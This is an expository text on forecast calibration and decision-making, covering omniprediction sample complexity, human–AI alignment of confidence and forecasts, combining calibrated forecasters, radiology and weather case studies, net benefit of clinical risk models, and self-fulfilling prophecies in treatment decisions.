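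Multicalibration rules this out because its proof treats each level set separately, so the guarantee holds even against a rival that uses a different rule in each. This stronger guarantee is called *swap omniprediction*. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) cites a proof that it is equivalent to multicalibration for convex losses.

### How much data omniprediction needs

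By 2026, researchers had shown that omniprediction needs less data than multicalibration. The table leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and the complexity of the comparison rules.

| Goal | Cases needed for error $\varepsilon$ | With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Minimising one known loss | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | ten thousand |
| Omniprediction | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | ten thousand |
| Calibration plus multiaccuracy | at least $\varepsilon^{-2.5}$ | at least a hundred thousand |
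| Multicalibration | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | a million |

The 2022 procedure needed about $\varepsilon^{-10}$ cases, or $10^{20}$ for an error of 0.01. Okoroafor and colleagues reduced this to $\varepsilon^{-2}$ by replacing full calibration with a weaker condition called *proper calibration*. It requires that, for every cut-off, the errors of all the forecasts above it nearly cancel, and so do the errors of those below it. Users can then predict their own average loss, because any decision about a yes-or-no event can be broken down into threshold decisions. However, proper calibration does not prevent swap regret. A user may do as well as every comparison rule and still be able to do better by recalibrating the forecast.

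Gibbs and Tibshirani proved that some such weakening is unavoidable. A forecaster can check calibration only by giving the same forecast to many cases, but multiaccuracy requires forecasts that vary with the inputs. Achieving both takes at least about $\varepsilon^{-2.5}$ cases, even with a single multiaccuracy test. In their experiments on simulated data and sales forecasts, methods designed to achieve both did worse than methods designed directly for omniprediction.

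Okoroafor and colleagues used randomised forecasts. Gibbs and Tibshirani achieved the same rate without randomisation for proper scoring rules, and Noarov and Roth did so for general losses in 2026, using the same method as for multicalibration. Noarov and Roth also covered *panprediction*, which requires omniprediction within each group.

Computing time is a separate problem. Okoroafor and colleagues' most data-efficient algorithm takes time proportional to the number of comparison rules, which may be extremely large. Their faster version uses a standard routine that finds the best rule for a given dataset, but it can need about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ cases for an error of $\varepsilon$, or a hundred million for an error of 0.01. They left open whether a fast algorithm could avoid needing the extra cases.

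Swap omniprediction requires more cases. According to *Improved Bounds for Swap Multicalibration and Swap Omniprediction* (2025), earlier results implied that it would take about $\varepsilon^{-10}$ cases for convex losses. Those results relied on *swap multicalibration*, which lets the tester choose a different group for each forecast value. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, has since shown that swap multicalibration takes about $d/\varepsilon^3$ cases, where $d$ measures the complexity of the collection of groups. Ordinary multicalibration takes about $1/\varepsilon^3 + d/\varepsilon^2$ cases if computing time is unlimited.

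### A guarantee only as good as its rivals

An omnipredictor can still forecast poorly if the rules it is compared with are poor. If those rules are only "always protect" and "never protect", a forecaster who says 0.5 every day for the farm's river is a perfect omnipredictor. The farm pays 3 and the mill pays 5, and neither fixed rule would cost either of them less. In the three-coin example, the inputs completely determine the outcome, yet a forecast of 0.5 does as well under every convex loss as any weighted sum of the coins.

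The guarantee for isotonic regression in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* is also a form of omniprediction, but it only covers comparisons with alternatives that use only the original forecast. Matching them does not recover information missing from that forecast.

Comparing the forecast with richer rules makes the guarantee stronger but requires more data. The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so a forecast may match the best rule overall and still do badly for a minority. A forecaster can extend the guarantee to particular groups by making the forecast multicalibrated for every combination of a group and a rule.

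The standard definition also assumes the loss depends only on the action and the outcome. Dwork and colleagues extend it to several outcomes and to losses that depend on information about the individual case, such as flood damage that varies with the type of day. Other researchers have developed versions for decisions under constraints, numerical outcomes, and forecasts that influence what they predict.

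Hullman doubted in 2024 that many of these ideas would work in practice, although she had heard several theorists say that communicating uncertainty was easy because one could just use a multicalibrated model. She found few experiments, and she asked how anyone could meet the data requirements when there are many possible outcomes or the inputs are hard to divide into groups. Later results cut those requirements sharply, and Meta's tests showed that multicalibration methods can improve models in large-scale use. The tests measured calibration and predictive accuracy, but they did not check whether users with different losses did as well as they would have with models trained for those losses.

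## What if the decision-maker knows something the forecaster does not?

An omnipredictor's guarantee compares it only with decision rules that use the forecaster's own inputs. But a decision-maker may have information that isn't in the forecaster's data. A doctor has talked to the patient, for example, and a household can see the river from its window. Knowing that the forecast is calibrated isn't enough to work out how to combine it with this information.

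Decision theorists raised this problem in the 1980s. In *Calibration and the Expert Problem*, French (1986) considered whether an expert's calibration matters to someone who knows little about an event and asks the expert for a probability. He suggested that calibration and refinement "cannot usefully be defined independently of the decision maker". DeGroot's useless forecaster, for example, is useless only to a listener who already knows the long-run frequency.

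In the same issue, Clemen (1986), in *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities*, criticised a rule that the decision theorist Peter Morris had derived for merging a decision-maker's probability with an expert's. The rule multiplies the corresponding odds. Suppose floods come on half of all days, the household's own gauge suggests a 70 percent chance today, and the forecaster also says 70 percent. Multiplying the odds of 7 to 3 by themselves gives 49 to 9, or a probability of 84 percent. That is correct if the two pieces of evidence are independent given whether a flood comes. If the forecaster reads the same gauge, the chance is still 70 percent. Clemen objected that the rule gives the decision-maker no way to express her beliefs about this dependence. To calibrate the expert's information properly, she has to work out how it relates to her own, which Morris had hoped to spare her.

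### A calibrated forecast and a view of the river

The dependence can even reverse the meaning of the household's evidence. Suppose a dam upstream releases water before wet weather. The river by the house then looks high in the morning, but the reservoir has room to hold back a moderate storm. A very large storm overwhelms the reservoir even after the release. The forecaster knows about the weather but not the dam, and gives a probability of 0.5 before moderate storms and 0.9 before large ones.

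| Forecast | River in the morning | Days | Floods | Flood frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Low | 300 | 180 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | High | 100 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | Low | 100 | 90 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | High | 300 | 270 | 0.9 |

Floods follow 200 of the 400 forecasts of 0.5 and 360 of the 400 forecasts of 0.9, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated overall. But the forecaster is miscalibrated within both low mornings and high mornings, because the forecasts of 0.5 should be 0.6 on low mornings and 0.2 on high mornings.

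The household's own observation also looks sensible by itself. Floods come on 72.5 percent of mornings when the river is high and 67.5 percent of mornings when it is low, so a high river is a mild warning. If the household combined this warning with a forecast of 0.5 as though the two were independent, it would estimate the chance of a flood at 0.53, but the actual frequency on days with that forecast and a high river is 0.2.

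With a barrier that costs 4 and prevents damage of 10, the household should raise the barrier every day except when the forecast is 0.5 and the river is high. That policy costs 3.75 a day on average. Trusting the forecast means raising the barrier every day, which costs 4 a day.

### Why sensible policies can all fall short

Hardly anyone would find the better policy by common sense, because it treats a worrying observation as a reason to worry less. Nina Corvelo Benz and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez proved a theorem about this difficulty in 2023. They consider a person who must decide whether to act on a yes-or-no event. She first rates her own confidence $h$ that the event will happen on a scale with a few levels, possibly using information the forecaster lacks. Then she sees the forecast $b$. Her policy determines whether she acts for each pair $(h, b)$.

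A policy is *monotone* if a decision-maker who acts at $(h, b)$ also acts at every pair where both numbers are at least as high. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect this of a rational person, who trusts a prediction more when its stated confidence is higher. By the theorem, even if the forecast is perfectly calibrated, every monotone policy may be worse than the best policy for someone who sees both numbers.

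The river is an example, with a high river counting as higher confidence in a flood. If a monotone policy raises the barrier when the forecast is 0.5 and the river is low, it must also raise it when the forecast is 0.5 and the river is high. At that forecast, the household can raise the barrier on both kinds of morning, which costs 4 a day overall, on neither, which costs at least 4.5, or only when the river is high, which is worse still, so no monotone policy gets the cost down to 3.75.

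### Alignment

What goes wrong is the order of the chances. Let $q(h,b)$ be the frequency of the event when the person's confidence is $h$ and the forecast is $b$. The forecast is *aligned* with her confidence if $q$ never falls when both rise or stay the same. (The word has nothing to do here with whether an AI system shares human values.) The *maximum alignment error* is the worst violation:

$$\alpha = \max_{h \le h',\; b \le b'} \big[\, q(h,b) - q(h',b') \,\big].$$

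For the river, $\alpha$ is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*, recall their earlier result that the shortfall of monotone policies is bounded in proportion to this error. A short argument gives one version of the bound. Give each pair $(h,b)$ a score, equal to the highest $q$ among all pairs that are no higher in either number, minus $\alpha/2$. The score never falls as $h$ or $b$ rises, so "act when the score reaches the threshold $t$" is a monotone policy. By the definition of $\alpha$, the score is also within $\alpha/2$ of $q$. The policy can therefore choose the wrong action only where $q$ is within $\alpha/2$ of the threshold, and a wrong action adds $\Delta\,|q - t|$ to the expected loss, where $\Delta$ is again the loss added by a false alarm plus the loss added by a miss. Some monotone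 policy thus falls short of the best one by at most

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta\,\alpha.$$

For the household this is 2 a day, exactly what it wastes on each of the 100 high mornings with a forecast of 0.5. Averaged over all 800 days, the waste is 0.25 a day.

Multicalibration removes the problem if the groups are the levels of the person's own confidence. Whenever the forecast is $b$, the event then happens with frequency $b$ at every level of her confidence, so $q(h,b) = b$ and the order cannot be wrong. If the frequencies are off by up to $\varepsilon$, the alignment error is at most $2\varepsilon$ and the bound is $\Delta\varepsilon$. In the river example, the corrected forecast before a moderate storm is 0.6 on low mornings and 0.2 on high mornings, and before a large storm it is 0.9. The household can trust these numbers and pay 3.75.

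Once the forecaster has corrected the forecast in this way, the household gains nothing more from looking at the river, because the forecast already accounts for what the river shows. But the forecaster has to ask the household what it sees before issuing the forecast. Someone's stated confidence may also leave out much of what she knows. If two very different observations both make a doctor "fairly confident", correcting for her confidence treats them the same.

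Alignment is a weaker requirement than multicalibration. A forecaster who said 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8 instead of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.9 would be miscalibrated but aligned, and a user could learn from experience where to set her cut-off.

### How alignment makes learning easier

A user who keeps records could also discover for herself that a high river before a moderate storm is good news, but she would have to learn about many combinations of forecast and her own confidence. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) works out how much alignment helps. With $H$ levels of her confidence, $B$ possible forecasts and $T$ decisions, no learning method can guarantee a total regret below about $\sqrt{HBT}$ in general. If the forecast is perfectly aligned, the best policy needs only one cut-off on the forecast for each level of her confidence.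 A learner who uses whichever cut-offs would have done best so far has a regret of about $\sqrt{HT\log T}$, which doesn't depend on $B$. With 4 levels of confidence, 100 possible forecasts and 10,000 decisions, the first expression is 2,000 and the second is about 600, ignoring constants.

They tested this by feeding records of earlier experiments to simulated learners. One set came from the card game described below. The other held 15,063 predictions by 471 people, who had an AI's advice as they dated paintings, spotted sarcasm, recognised American cities or guessed incomes from census data. None of the data were perfectly aligned, but the learner that looked for cut-offs had less regret than one that treated every combination separately, except on the census task.

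The cut-off method works without full alignment because it requires only that the event become more frequent as the forecast rises, at each level of the person's confidence. In the river example, the frequency rises from 0.6 to 0.9 on mornings when the river is low and from 0.2 to 0.9 when it is high. A household that keeps a separate cut-off for each kind of morning would eventually find the best policy, provided it follows its records over its intuition about a high river. The method also assumes that the user sees the outcome whatever she does, which is not true for a bank, since it never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid.

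### The card game

In their 2025 paper, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez recruited 703 people online to study whether alignment helps people in practice. In each of 24 rounds, a computer picked one card at random from a pile of 65 red and black cards. The participant saw 21 cards from the pile, stated how confident she was that the picked card was red, and guessed its colour. She then saw an AI's probability of red and could change her guess. She won a point if her final guess was right and lost one if it was wrong, and each point was worth £0.12 at the end.

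The researchers made the AI calibrated by using two kinds of pile for each probability it could give, one with more red cards than forecast and one with fewer by the same number. Every participant was given both kinds. The researchers varied alignment by changing which cards people saw. In one group of about 100 people, the visible cards were a fair sample. In another, the computer skewed them away from the AI's forecast, so a pile that was redder than forecast looked redder still. In a third, it skewed them towards the forecast and past it, so a pile that was redder than forecast tended to look blacker than it was. This last skew produces the same pattern as in the river example, where higher confidence goes with a lower chance for a given forecast.

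A fourth group saw cards skewed towards the AI's number but received corrected probabilities. The correction, multicalibration with respect to the player's confidence, used data from 302 other participants. The researchers sorted these participants' games by four levels of confidence and five ranges of the AI's number, then replaced the number with the average share of red cards in each combination.

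The table gives the errors that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez measured. The expected alignment error averages the violations over all ordered pairs.

| Visible cards | Expected alignment error | Maximum alignment error | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair sample | 0.0003 | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Skewed away from the AI's number | 0.00065 | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Skewed towards it | 0.00693 | 0.20 | 0.036 |
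| Skewed towards it, corrected AI | 0.00236 | 0.12 | 0.033 |

The correction cut the expected alignment error to about a third and hardly changed the calibration error. Among the three groups with the uncorrected AI, the worst-aligned group had the lowest measured calibration error, so a calibration check would have rated the AI best in the group where it was hardest to use.

The researchers knew what was in the whole pile, so they counted the majority colour as the best guess, whatever card the computer picked. They compared how often people ended with the best guess, separately for rounds in which their initial guess was right or wrong by this standard. The strength of evidence is the probability that the rate really is higher divided by the probability that it is not.

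| Comparison | Initial guess wrong | Initial guess right |
|---|---|---|
| Each better-aligned group, against the worst-aligned | at least +0.15 (ratio above 100) | −0.01 and −0.02 (ratios below 1) |
| Corrected AI, against uncorrected, same kind of cards | +0.02 (ratio 2.59) | +0.02 (ratio above 100) |

People in the better-aligned groups were much more likely to correct a mistake and very slightly more likely to abandon a good guess. The correction gave a small gain in both cases. The evidence of a gain is decisive for good guesses but weak for mistakes, where a ratio of 2.59 means a probability of about 72 percent that there was any gain.

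The theorem does not explain the gap of 0.15, because it limits what the best monotone policy can achieve, and that limit barely differed between the groups when Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez calculated it. The way the cards were skewed is a more likely explanation. Suppose a pile is 45 percent red and the AI gives 38 percent. In the group with cards skewed away from the AI's number, the participant sees too many red cards and may wrongly guess red, but the AI's number points to black. Whenever the skew misleads someone in that group, the AI's number points to the right colour. Now suppose the pile is 55 percent red and the AI gives 46 percent. With cards skewed towards the AI's number, the participant sees too many black cards and wrongly guesses black, and the AI's number also points to black. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez did find that people and the AI disagreed more often in the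 better-aligned groups, which gave more opportunities for the AI's number to correct people's mistakes.

The comparison between the corrected and uncorrected AI is cleaner because the cards follow the same pattern and only the advice changes. So the effect of 0.02 in this comparison is the better estimate of what a developer could gain by multicalibrating an existing model, at least with a correction this coarse. The researchers expect a larger effect from finer bins or more data.

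The true probability is known in a card game, so the researchers could tell a bad decision from bad luck, which nobody can do in a hospital. But they chose how the players' information related to the AI's, so the experiment doesn't show how often doctors or loan officers face an AI as badly aligned as the one in the worst group. The players also needed no expertise, had only 24 rounds to learn, and believed that the AI saw the whole pile, because the instructions told them so.

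### Several calibrated forecasters at once

A decision-maker with a well-calibrated opinion of her own is in the same position as someone who consults two forecasters. In *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, Guo, Li and Mu (2026) ask what she can conclude if she knows only that both forecasters are calibrated. Sometimes she can conclude a lot, as in their example of two forecasters who cover the same period.

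| Days | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Actual chance of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Middle third | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Last third | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Because both forecasters are calibrated, the last column can be worked out from their forecasts. B says 2/3 only in the first third of the days, so it rains on 2/3 of those days. A says 1/3 throughout the first two thirds, so it rains on 1/3 of those days overall. All of that rain falls in the first third, so the middle third must be dry, although both forecasters gave it a 1/3 chance of rain. If the event were a flood, the household with a barrier costing 4 would pay an average of 3.56 a day using either forecaster alone and 2.67 using both.

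The town with the alarm and all-clear forecasters could have found its 0.5 chance of a flood in the same way. The alarm forecaster's 0.4 is followed by 256 floods, and 16 of them fall on the all-clear forecaster's safe days. Subtracting those leaves 240 floods on the other 480 days.

In most cases there are too many unknowns for this. In another example from Guo and colleagues, floods come on half of all days and each pair of forecasts occurs with the frequency shown. The last two columns follow from their figures, one under the assumption that the forecasters' evidence is independent given the outcome, and the other under the assumption only that both forecasters are calibrated.

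| A | B | Share of days | Chance if independent | Chances consistent with calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/6 | 26% | 0.09 | 0 to 0.27 |
| 1/3 | 3/4 | 24% | 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.70 |
| 2/3 | 1/6 | 17% | 0.29 | 0 to 0.43 |
| 2/3 | 3/4 | 33% | 0.86 | 0.79 to 1 |

A user who loses 1 from a false alarm and 3 from a miss should act when the chance of the event is above 1/4. When A forecasts 2/3 and B forecasts 1/6, she should act if their evidence is independent. But the chance on those days could also be zero, and checking each forecaster's calibration could not reveal this. This is Clemen's problem again, with the second forecaster in place of the decision-maker's own opinion.

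Guo and colleagues suggest choosing the rule with the best guaranteed result across all the probabilities consistent with calibration, much as Kiyani and colleagues do for a single forecast that passes only some tests. If the forecasters are perfectly calibrated, this guarantee is never worse than the result of following the best one alone. In the example, the rule guarantees an average loss of 0.357, the same as following B alone, while someone who knew that the evidence was independent would lose 0.333 on average.

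A standard optimisation method finds the cautious rule quickly if the list of possible forecast pairs is short. The list grows fast with more forecasters. Five forecasters with ten possible forecasts each can produce 100,000 combinations. If the combinations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, a user can learn the cautious rule from the forecasts alone. If she also sees outcomes, she can be less cautious, because she can learn which action works best for each combination, and calibration then matters much less to her.

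### Radiologists and an AI's second opinion

Professionals who get advice from an AI have to judge this dependence without a table. The best evidence comes from a large collection of chest X-ray readings described in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026). The collection contains probability judgements by 227 professional radiologists on 324 cases. In the main design, 159 of them each read 60 cases, 15 in each of four conditions, which varied whether they saw an AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history.

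Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and their co-authors found in 2023 that the AI's predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), they traced this to radiologists giving the AI's prediction too little weight and neglecting the statistical dependence between it and their own information. Clemen's argument applies to the second error. A radiologist and an AI that look at the same X-ray share much of their evidence, so their agreement should add less confidence than agreement between two independent opinions would.

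*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) reanalysed the data and found that radiologists who were less accurate without the AI improved more with it. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence was closer to their actual accuracy improved more. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the user's calibration matters as well as the forecaster's, because users need to know how good their own judgement is to tell when to defer to the forecast.

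Records from everyday practice are harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists reported a clot on 84.1 percent of the scans that the AI had flagged, overruling about one flag in six, and reported none on 97.2 percent of the others. Those rates alone cannot show whether the radiologists were using something the AI had missed or giving the AI too little weight, as happened in the experiment.

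## What has been found in weather forecasting, medicine and policy?

Weather is a good place to test whether better forecasts lead to better decisions, because outcomes are recorded every day and a farmer's response to a frost forecast doesn't affect whether frost comes. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2026) compares two weather models, first by the usual scores and then by the costs to people who act on their forecasts.

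### Frost, heat and wind

One of the models, IFS ENS, is the ensemble system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It simulates the physics of the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting conditions. The other, ArchesWeatherGen (Arches), is a machine-learning model trained on past weather to generate possible futures. Raeth and Ludwig took 50 simulated futures from each model for each day of 2021, up to 15 days ahead, and tested them on decisions in Europe.

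Raeth and Ludwig could not find a weather decision with an existing loss function, so they made up plausible ones. In the frost task, a farmer decides whether to protect a crop that dies at or below a temperature $\theta$ and is safe from 3°C above it. The loss is $10r$ for a missed frost and $10(1-r)$ for needless protection, and losses change linearly over the 3 degrees in between. If $r$ is 0.6, a miss loses 6 and a false alarm loses 4. Apart from the in-between temperatures, the farmer's decision threshold is then 0.4, the same as for the household by the river. They varied $r$, and varied $\theta$ from −4 to 4°C, to cover farmers with different crops and costs.

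The heat task has the same form, with $\theta$ between 30 and 38°C. In the wind task, the owner of a wind farm either promises to deliver one of ten amounts of power or switches the turbines off. The owner pays a penalty for delivering less than promised.

For each forecast, the simulated user takes the action with the lowest average cost over the 50 futures. Raeth and Ludwig report the cost she incurs and the *cost gap*, the absolute difference between that cost and the one she expected. The cost gap is meant to measure decision calibration, under which users predict their average losses correctly. But Raeth and Ludwig calculate the gap for each forecast before averaging, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel.

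The average gap between expected and actual loss can be smaller for a wrong forecast than for a correct one. Suppose the chance of a flood is 0.3, the forecast is also 0.3, and a household that leaves its barrier down loses 10 in a flood and nothing otherwise. The household leaves the barrier down and expects to lose 3, so the gap is 7 on 30 percent of days and 3 on the rest, or 4.2 on average. If the forecast were wrongly 0, the household would still leave the barrier down, but the average gap would be only 3. The average loss is a better guide to forecast quality, because no forecast can lead to a lower expected loss than the true probabilities.

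The table compares Arches with IFS ENS. The forecast score is the continuous ranked probability score, a proper scoring rule that adds up the Brier scores for "no warmer than $d$ degrees" over every temperature $d$ (and likewise for wind speed).

| Task | Forecast score | Cost gap | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost, 15 days ahead | About the same | From 19% smaller to 15% larger | From 15% lower to 11% higher |
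| Heat, 10 days ahead, high $\theta$ | About the same | Up to 18% smaller | Up to 9% lower |
| Wind power, 1 day ahead | Slightly worse | Smaller at the highest penalty | Slightly lower |

In the frost task, Arches was better for hardy crops, which only severe cold damages, and IFS ENS was better for sensitive ones. A farmer comparing their forecast scores would have seen no difference, because the score gives weight to every temperature. An advantage around −4°C can offset a disadvantage around 4°C, but a farmer with one crop is affected by only one of them. The ranking also varied by region. In the heat task, Arches did better around the Mediterranean than in central Europe, where temperatures were often so far below the higher thresholds that both models led to the same decision.

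At the longer lead times, where the frost results differed most, Raeth and Ludwig found no consistent warm or cold bias that could explain the pattern. The differences also remained when both kinds of error cost the same. For wind power, the two models performed similarly on every measure. Raeth and Ludwig suspect this is because the owner's choice, like the forecast score, depends on the whole range of wind speeds.

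The percentages are the largest differences found across many versions of each task, in a single year. Raeth and Ludwig checked each model against a different reconstruction of the actual weather, which may explain part of these differences. The study is therefore better evidence that the ranking of models depends on the decision than that a particular farmer should switch models.

### Net benefit

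Doctors can rarely put a cost on a missed cancer, but they can often say how likely cancer would have to be before they ordered a biopsy. *Net benefit* works from that threshold $t$. At exactly that risk, the expected gain from finding a cancer equals the expected harm of a needless biopsy, so $t \times \text{gain} = (1-t) \times \text{harm}$, and the harm is $t/(1-t)$ of the gain. If a policy finds $TP$ cancers (true positives) and causes $FP$ needless biopsies (false positives) among $n$ patients, its net benefit is

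$$\text{NB}(t) = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

With a threshold of 20 percent, finding one cancer is worth four needless biopsies. Treating no one always has a net benefit of zero. A policy's net benefit equals the average loss it saves compared with never acting, divided by the gain from one true positive, so it ranks policies the same way average loss does. For the household with the second river forecaster, the net benefit is (5 − 3.5)/6 = 0.25.

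Suppose 1,000 patients fall into three groups. In the first group of 500, 2 percent have cancer, compared with 30 percent in the second group of 300 and 50 percent in the third group of 200, for a total of 200 cases. One model gives the true risk for each group. A second gives 0.4, 8 and 17 percent, and a third gives 6, 59 and 77 percent. All three rank the patients in the same order, so they have the same *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with cancer has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient without it (counting ties as half).

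| Policy | Net benefit, threshold 10% | Net benefit, threshold 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everyone | 0.111 | −1 |
| Calibrated model | 0.156 | 0 |
| Model with risks too low | 0.089 | 0 |
| Model with risks too high | 0.156 | −0.05 |

At a threshold of 10 percent, a hospital using the calibrated model biopsies 500 patients and finds 190 cancers, so the model's net benefit is 0.19 − 0.31/9. With the model whose risks are too low, the hospital biopsies only the last 200 patients and misses half of the cancers. It would do better to biopsy everyone. The model whose risks are too high does no harm at that threshold, but someone with a threshold of 60 percent, perhaps for a harsh treatment, would do better to treat no one than to follow it.

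*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives a simple test for such cases. A model beats treating no one exactly when the event rate among the patients it flags is above the threshold, and it beats treating everyone exactly when the rate among the other patients is below the threshold. In the example, the model with low risks leaves 800 patients unflagged, and 100 of them have cancer. That rate of 12.5 percent is above the 10 percent threshold, so the model does worse than treating everyone.

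A calibrated model is expected to do at least as well as treating everyone or treating no one, because the no-regret guarantee covers policies that ignore the forecast. But Hoessly points out that the model can still do worse than one of these policies within a subgroup of patients, as one would expect from grouping loss.

### When a medical model does harm

In *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*, Van Calster and Vickers (2015) examined how different kinds of miscalibration affect net benefit. They simulated 500,000 patients at a time, calculated each one's true risk, and then distorted the risks without changing their order. They called a model harmful if its net benefit was below that of treating everyone or treating no one.

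Distorting the risks lowered net benefit, except at thresholds where the distorted forecast happened to be right. Models that underestimated risk could be harmful at thresholds below the overall event rate, and models that overestimated it could be harmful at thresholds above that rate. *Overfitted* models, whose forecasts are too extreme, could be harmful at thresholds on either side. Models whose forecasts were too close to the average were never harmful. They resemble the timid river forecaster, whose forecasts of 0.7 and 0.3 should have been 0.9 and 0.1. If such a model puts a patient's risk below a low threshold, the true risk is even lower, so leaving the patient untreated is right. Miscalibration did less damage when the model ranked patients well or when the threshold was near the event rate.

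Van Calster and Vickers then examined a real case. After chemotherapy for testicular cancer that has spread, surgeons often remove lymph nodes, which does no good if the remaining tissue is benign. A model built on 150 Norwegian patients to predict benign tissue had an AUC of 0.85. On 315 patients from Indiana, the AUC was 0.77 and the forecasts were much too extreme. At thresholds up to 0.15, doctors would have done better to assume that everyone's tissue was benign, and between 0.65 and 0.90 they would have done better to assume that no one's was. Recalibration removed the harm at all thresholds, although this result is somewhat optimistic because the recalibration was fitted and tested on the same Indiana patients.

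In published medical studies, miscalibrated risk models were harmful at some decision thresholds. A version of the Framingham heart risk score overestimated the ten-year risk for British patients, among whom 6.6 percent of women and 8.7 percent of men developed cardiovascular disease. The score was harmful at thresholds of about 20 percent and above. Two prostate cancer models were tested in a group where 41 percent had the disease. One underestimated low risks and was harmful at some low thresholds, while the other overestimated high risks and was harmful at some high ones.

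Newer models have similar faults. Hoessly fitted a simple model to records of seriously ill hospital patients, using only age and blood pressure. It did worse than treating everyone at thresholds between about 0.10 and 0.23. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts coronary aneurysms in Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels that mostly affects young children. Its developers gave the rare cases extra weight during training, and at first it predicted about 18 times as many aneurysms as occurred. Lowering all the forecasts together corrected the total, but the high forecasts were still too high. The corrected model was better than treating everyone or no one at thresholds from 0.01 to 0.28, but above that it was no better than treating no one.

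A hospital that bases a decision on a single risk threshold does not need to correct every forecast. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* proves that if higher scores always mean higher event rates, a score has the highest net benefit of all its recalibrated versions if and only if it is calibrated at that threshold.

### When acting on the forecast changes the outcome

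Net benefit takes each patient's outcome as given and measures only whether the model flagged the right people. That makes sense for a biopsy, which does not affect whether a tumour is present. Survival forecasts are different because doctors use them to choose treatments that affect survival.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to keep it for patients who are likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours also respond better to radiotherapy.

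The paper gives no survival rates for this example, so take 500 patients of each kind and suppose that they survive for six months at these rates:

| Tumour | Forecast | Survival, everyone treated | Survival, only slow-growing treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fast-growing | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The model is perfectly calibrated on the hospital's records. The hospital then treats only patients with a forecast above 0.5, and 100 more patients die within six months. The patients who lose the treatment are the only ones it helped. Yet the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart. Anyone monitoring the model by its AUC would conclude that it had improved.

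A calibration check would reveal the change, since only 20 percent of the patients with a forecast of 0.4 now survive. The usual remedy is to update the model, which would lower the forecast for fast-growing tumours to 0.2. That forecast is correct as long as the hospital withholds the treatment, which it does because of the forecast. The updated model passes every calibration check, but in every 1,000 patients, another 100 who could have lived longer die.

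A helpful model can look bad for the same reason. Suppose another hospital had treated no one, so its survival forecasts were 0.6 for one group of patients and 0.2 for the other. It now gives radiotherapy to the group with the lower forecast, and their survival doubles to 0.4. The AUC falls from 0.71 to 0.60 and the forecasts are no longer calibrated, so the hospital might withdraw the model if it judged it by either measure.

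van Amsterdam and colleagues show that harmful models of this kind do not require unusual treatments. If a treatment helps everyone and doctors reserve it for patients with good forecasts, the AUC never falls. In their numerical experiments, it sometimes rose by more than 0.1 while patients were being harmed. They mention small cell lung cancer as a real case where doctors use a prognostic score to avoid over-treating patients who are likely to do badly. That is harmful only if the treatment would have helped those patients.

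### Calibrated before and after

The same paper proves that a model which is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it is "not useful" for treatment decisions. In its setting, patients differ in one yes-or-no feature $x$, such as fast or slow growth, and the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one. Let $\pi_0(x)$ be 1 if the old policy treated patients of type $x$ and 0 if it did not, and let $\pi_f(x)$ be the same for the new policy. If $p_1(x)$ and $p_0(x)$ are the chances of survival with and without treatment, the survival rate of each type changes by

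$$\big(\pi_f(x) - \pi_0(x)\big)\,\big(p_1(x) - p_0(x)\big).$$

Each type of patient has its own forecast, so the model can be calibrated both times only if this change is zero for both types. For each type, this means that either the hospital treats those patients as it did before or the treatment does not affect whether they survive.

The algebra is right, but "not useful" is too strong when treatment has drawbacks. If the first hospital had instead withdrawn radiotherapy from the patients with slow-growing tumours, survival would have stayed at 0.6 and 0.4, the forecasts would have stayed calibrated, and 500 people would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did nothing for them. The theorem rules out only a change in the outcome that the model predicts. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave other cases to future work, including features with more than two values and hospitals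 whose earlier treatment varied from patient to patient.

### Forecasts under each action

The hospital was using the wrong forecast. "How likely is this patient to survive?" has no single answer if survival depends on the treatment, and the model's answer assumed that treatment would continue as before. The hospital needed two forecasts for each patient, $p_1(x)$ and $p_0(x)$. If $h$ is the burden of the side effects, measured as a share of the value of surviving for six months, it should treat whenever

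$$p_1(x) - p_0(x) > h.$$

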